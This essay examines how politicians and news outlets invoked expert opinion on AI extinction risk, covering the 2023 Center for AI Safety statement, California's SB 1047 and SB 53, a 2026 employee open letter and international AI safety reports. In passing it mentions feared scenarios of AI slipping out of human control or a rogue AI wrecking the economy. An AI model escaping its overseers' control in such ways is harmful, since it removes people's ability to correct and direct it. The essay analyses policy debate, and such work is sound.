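On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Philosophers, climate scientists and a former president of Estonia also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

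The sentence proposes no policy and gives no probability, so a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it as readily as one who puts it at 50%. The signatures also don't show what share of researchers agree, because nobody recorded how many people declined or never heard about it. The press release cites a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. It cites no survey of researchers, although AI Impacts had carried one out the year before.

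News outlets described the same signatories as different kinds of authorities. The press release credited the warning to "Top AI Scientists", while DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) credited it to executives. STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* called them "leading scientists" and, three paragraphs later, "industry leaders". Each description is defensible because both groups signed, but a reader who trusts scientists and distrusts companies could reasonably take the warning more seriously when it is credited to scientists.

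Some reports overstated the agreement. Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, wrote that the world's biggest creators of AI were "screaming in unison", which was untrue because Meta was not among them. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) was more sceptical and raised the possibility that executives wanted a say when governments wrote the rules. But its doubts came from two technology writers, and it quoted no researcher who considered extinction unlikely.

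Heads of government then used the statement as a summary of expert opinion. In September 2023, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen read it to the European Parliament as a warning from "leading AI developers, academics and experts" (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). She also called for a global body on AI like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments.

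Six weeks later, the British prime minister quoted the statement in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), attributing it to "hundreds of the world's leading AI experts" and adding that some experts think extinction will never happen. A listener could not tell whether these doubters were a handful of people or half the field. Sunak also argued that leaders must take the risk seriously when so many of the technology's biggest developers warn of it, which treats the companies' warnings as an admission of danger rather than as marketing.

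Some of the policies in these speeches predate the statement, so it cannot have caused them. The Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, and the British government announced its £100 million AI taskforce in April 2023, a month before the statement. Britain's AI Safety Institute and the proposal for an international expert panel came afterwards, so the statement may have contributed to them. But Sunak had met the heads of major AI companies the week before the statement appeared, according to STV News, and may have heard the same warning at that meeting.

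Sunak accepted the warning without committing to new laws. In the same speech, he said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", and gave as one reason that it is hard to write laws for something nobody fully understands.

Dissenting experts appeared mostly in the reaction to the speech. In the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023), the engineer Lionel Tarassenko cautioned that extrapolation is "a very inexact process". Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported experts' complaints that the government was still too focused on speculative catastrophes. Their objection was about priorities and would hold even if every signatory were right that the risk exists.

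### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to assess whether a model could cause "critical harm" and take precautions against it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), such harm included mass casualties from weapons built with AI's help, but also a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. A researcher could therefore support the bill without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

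Legislators nevertheless read a good deal about extinction. The committee's June 2024 analysis opens with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies warning of it. To show that many people fear existential risk, the analysis also quotes the 2023 statement and an earlier letter calling for a six-month pause. The objections it quotes come from the California Chamber of Commerce and concern how the bill would work. A legislator who relied on these passages could easily have concluded that experts were on one side and business on the other.

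In August, experts publicly disagreed about the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, opposed it in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (2024), published in Fortune on 6 August. The next day, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024). Bengio then argued for the bill in his own Fortune op-ed (2024). Researchers from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California had meanwhile written against it, according to CalChamber (2024).

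An article in Fortune (2024) described Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress as siding with the "Godmother of AI" against two "godfathers". The matching nicknames make the two sides look equally authoritative, but readers can't tell from them what each side knows or how many researchers agree with it.

A headline such as "AI experts split over safety bill" also leaves out what the dispute was about. Li argued that the bill would harm smaller developers, who were already at a disadvantage. Bengio and colleagues replied that few small companies could afford to train a model the bill covered. Both sides were forecasting a law's economic effects, which computer scientists are not specially trained to do. Li could have made the same argument while putting the chance of catastrophe at 20%. A reader who saw only the headline would probably assume that the experts disagreed about the danger.

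Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also said the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. But he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

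Newsom wrote in his veto message that any Californian law "must be based on empirical evidence and science", but he did not name a researcher or mention that experts disagreed. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, praised the veto, also saying that rules on AI risk should rest on empirical data (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked such a basis "patently absurd".

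Their disagreement depends on what counts as evidence. If Newsom meant tests of what AI systems can do, companies and governments can supply them. If he meant data on how often AI causes catastrophes, nobody can supply it until a catastrophe has happened, and he had just said that California should not wait for one.

Newsom's choice of advisers is better evidence of whom he trusted. On the day of the veto, he announced that Li would help lead the state's work on safeguards, along with the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the computer scientist Jennifer Tour Chayes (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). Fortune (2024) pointed out that Li had been a vocal opponent of the bill and that her AI company had raised $230 million. The documents don't show whether Li's arguments persuaded Newsom or he picked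 an eminent scientist who already agreed with him.

The division among experts delayed legislation only briefly. The three advisers' group published its final report in June 2025, and Newsom signed a new bill by Wiener, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. The California Governor's Office (2025) published a joint statement by Li, Cuéllar and Chayes with the announcement. According to Wiener's office, the new bill turned companies' voluntary commitments into law. The state senators had never been very divided, passing SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 and SB 53 by 37 to none, so the governor was the one who had needed persuading.

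### From the July letter to the November proposals

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter to the US government. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, and the number soon passed 1,200. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that progress.

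The AI workers did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that the tools were for use if a slowdown became necessary, but the headline mentioned only an "AI slowdown plan". The headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also used the word "slowdown".

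Unlike the 2023 statement, this letter allows a rough estimate of how many people signed out of those who could have. Andrew Trask compared the signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who signed | Employees | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
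| All three | 4.2% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

Anthropic had 21% of the employees in the table but supplied half of the signatures, so the letter is better evidence of opinion there than at Google. It shows that at least 1,095 people hold its view, but not whether most of their colleagues do. The 96% of employees who didn't sign may not have disagreed. Many of them presumably work in sales or law, and others may not have heard of the letter in time.

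The letter was partly a statement by the companies. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. Anthropic's chief executive signed, and both companies endorsed the letter. An employee takes little risk by signing something the boss has signed, so the signature is weaker evidence of strong conviction than a resignation would be.

The letter never mentions extinction. Nate Soares, who wants a much stronger warning, complained that its phrase "emerging risks" could mean today's security failures or the replacement of humanity. thezvi agrees that the phrase is as ambiguous as possible, but defends it as necessary to get so many people to sign. This is a general problem with open letters, since wording broad enough to suit many signatories reveals little about what any of them believe.

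Soares also described experts as divided between those who put the chance that AI will destroy civilisation at 2–20% and those who put it above 90%. That leaves out many lower estimates, such as the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. A legislator who heard only Soares's summary would think that even the most optimistic experts put the chance at 2%.

In early September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligent AI and halting advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules. They announced the plan the week before Jacob Coxon resigned, so his warning cannot have prompted it, but the warning gave Sanders new evidence to cite. According to Common Dreams, Sanders wrote that "the very people building this technology" admit it could threaten humanity's future.

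Sanders treated worried insiders as representative of expert opinion, but their fears do not by themselves support his remedy. The July signatories had asked for tools that governments could use later, and some said they did not want to stop. A senator can cite people as witnesses to the danger while disagreeing with them about what to do, provided the audience can tell that the witnesses share the senator's concern but not the proposed remedy.

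The warnings also impressed politicians outside the left. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Lichtenberg describes the political response as immediate and bipartisan. A former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. These reactions are not policy decisions, and a senator who fears the risk may still vote against regulation.

In November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei set out a more detailed plan in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Leading developers would have to assess risks and allow outside testing, and the government could block risky training. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause. In December, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture",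 meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself.

Sacks's charge concerns Amodei's motives, so it could be true whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% or 50%. It is more plausible for some parts of the plan than for others. Paperwork and testing costs weigh most on smaller developers, which would help Anthropic, but the waiting period would mainly restrict the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. If reporters presented the exchange as a dispute between an expert who fears catastrophe and an official who doesn't, they would be describing a disagreement that neither man expressed there.

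### Famous names instead of surveys

These episodes produced very different policies, but politicians and campaigners established what experts thought in much the same way:

| Document | Whose view stands for expert opinion | Survey of experts cited? |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, press release | The signatories | No |
| von der Leyen, speech | The 2023 statement | No |
| Sunak, speech | The 2023 statement and unnamed doubters | No |
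| Bengio and colleagues, letter | The four professors themselves | No |
| Newsom, veto message | Nobody by name | No |
| Senator Scott Wiener's office, reply to the veto | Hinton and Bengio | Yes |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | The signatories and "leading AI companies" | No |
| Sanders, posts in September | People who build AI | No |

The exception is *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Its background notes report that 70% of AI researchers want safety prioritized more and that 73% are substantially or extremely concerned about AI falling into the hands of dangerous groups. The notes don't name the survey, but both figures match the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The second figure suited a bill about weapons and cyberattacks. Wiener's office did not mention that most of the same researchers expected more good than harm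 from advanced AI.

That omission suggests one reason why politicians seldom cite surveys. An opponent can find a figure in the same survey that supports the other side, but cannot dispute that Hinton supports a bill. A famous supporter can also speak at a hearing or write an op-ed. So legislators learn about expert opinion much as newspaper readers do, from a few well-known people.

### How legislators respond to divided advice

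No published experiment appears to have tested whether legislators decide differently when they are told that experts disagree about AI than when they are told that experts agree. Research on other subjects shows that evidence can influence politicians. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which telling Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. But the letters were cheap and the research was clear, so the mayors had little reason to resist.

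In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret information about public services. The politicians tended to interpret it to fit their existing views, and did so more when given more evidence. If the same is true of AI, a longer list of experts on each side may make it easier for legislators to find one who agrees with them.

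Disagreement among experts need not always change a policy decision. Suppose a safety rule costs $10 billion and would cut the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of the catastrophe is above 1%, because a tenth of 1% of $10 trillion is $10 billion. A legislator who hears one expert say 5% and another 20% can support the rule without deciding who is right. If a third expert says 0.4%, the disagreement matters, because the rule would not be worth its cost at that probability.

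William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan, reasoned this way when he said, according to Common Dreams, that even a 5% chance of disasters such as a rogue AI wrecking the economy was too great. He then called for a pause on AI models and data centres. A pause would cost far more than $10 billion, so justifying it would require a higher probability of disaster or a larger benefit. Legislators who say only that experts disagree have not weighed probability and benefit against cost. It would be more useful to ask whether the experts disagree about anything that would change the decision.

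### Reports that speak for many experts

Sunak and von der Leyen both wanted an AI equivalent of the IPCC. The closest result is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and about a hundred experts write, with advice from government nominees. It covers each claim separately, so it can record agreement on some and disagreement on others. In the first full edition, from January 2025, the experts broadly agreed that current systems could not cause a loss of control, but reported that some experts considered a future loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

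The 2026 edition reached a similar judgment about today's systems. But because phrases like "some experts" give no numbers, the report is more useful for identifying what experts disagree about than for showing how many hold each view.

Bengio, who chairs the report, signed the 2023 statement and campaigned for SB 1047, so sceptics may suspect that the report leans towards alarm. The large number of contributors makes such a bias less likely, but readers could judge this better if the report gave each contributor's estimates.

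Governments approve the IPCC's summary line by line, which makes it slow to produce but awkward for them to disown afterwards. Governments had no control over the AI report's content, which protects it from political editing but makes it easier for a government that dislikes the conclusions to ignore them.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and are supposed to produce a yearly policy-relevant summary that makes no recommendations. Under that mandate, the panel could have assessed whether large models were more dangerous than small ones, the question behind Newsom's main objection to SB 1047, but could not have advised him on whether to sign the bill.

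Neither body had much visible influence on the episodes described here. When Bengio and colleagues wrote to Newsom in August 2024, they relied on their own standing as experts "who understand these systems most" and did not mention the interim version of the international report, which Bengio had published as its chair three months earlier. In 2026 neither the report nor the UN panel appears in "Pacing the Frontier", or in the articles by Lichtenberg and Common Dreams about the September warnings. This is a small selection, and officials may well read such reports without citing them. But campaigners have little use for a long document about expert disagreement, and such documents rarely come out on the day a reporter needs one.

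California's working group shows that politicians do use collective advice in some circumstances. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) traces the new bill to the working group, and the group to the veto. The governor would have found the advice harder to reject because he had asked for it himself, and Wiener had a specific bill ready to adapt to it. The group was also advising on what the state should do, which the UN panel is not allowed to do.

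An international body could survey a defined group of researchers every year and publish the results with its report. When committee clerks or reporters cite a famous person's view, they could then easily add the percentage of researchers who hold it.
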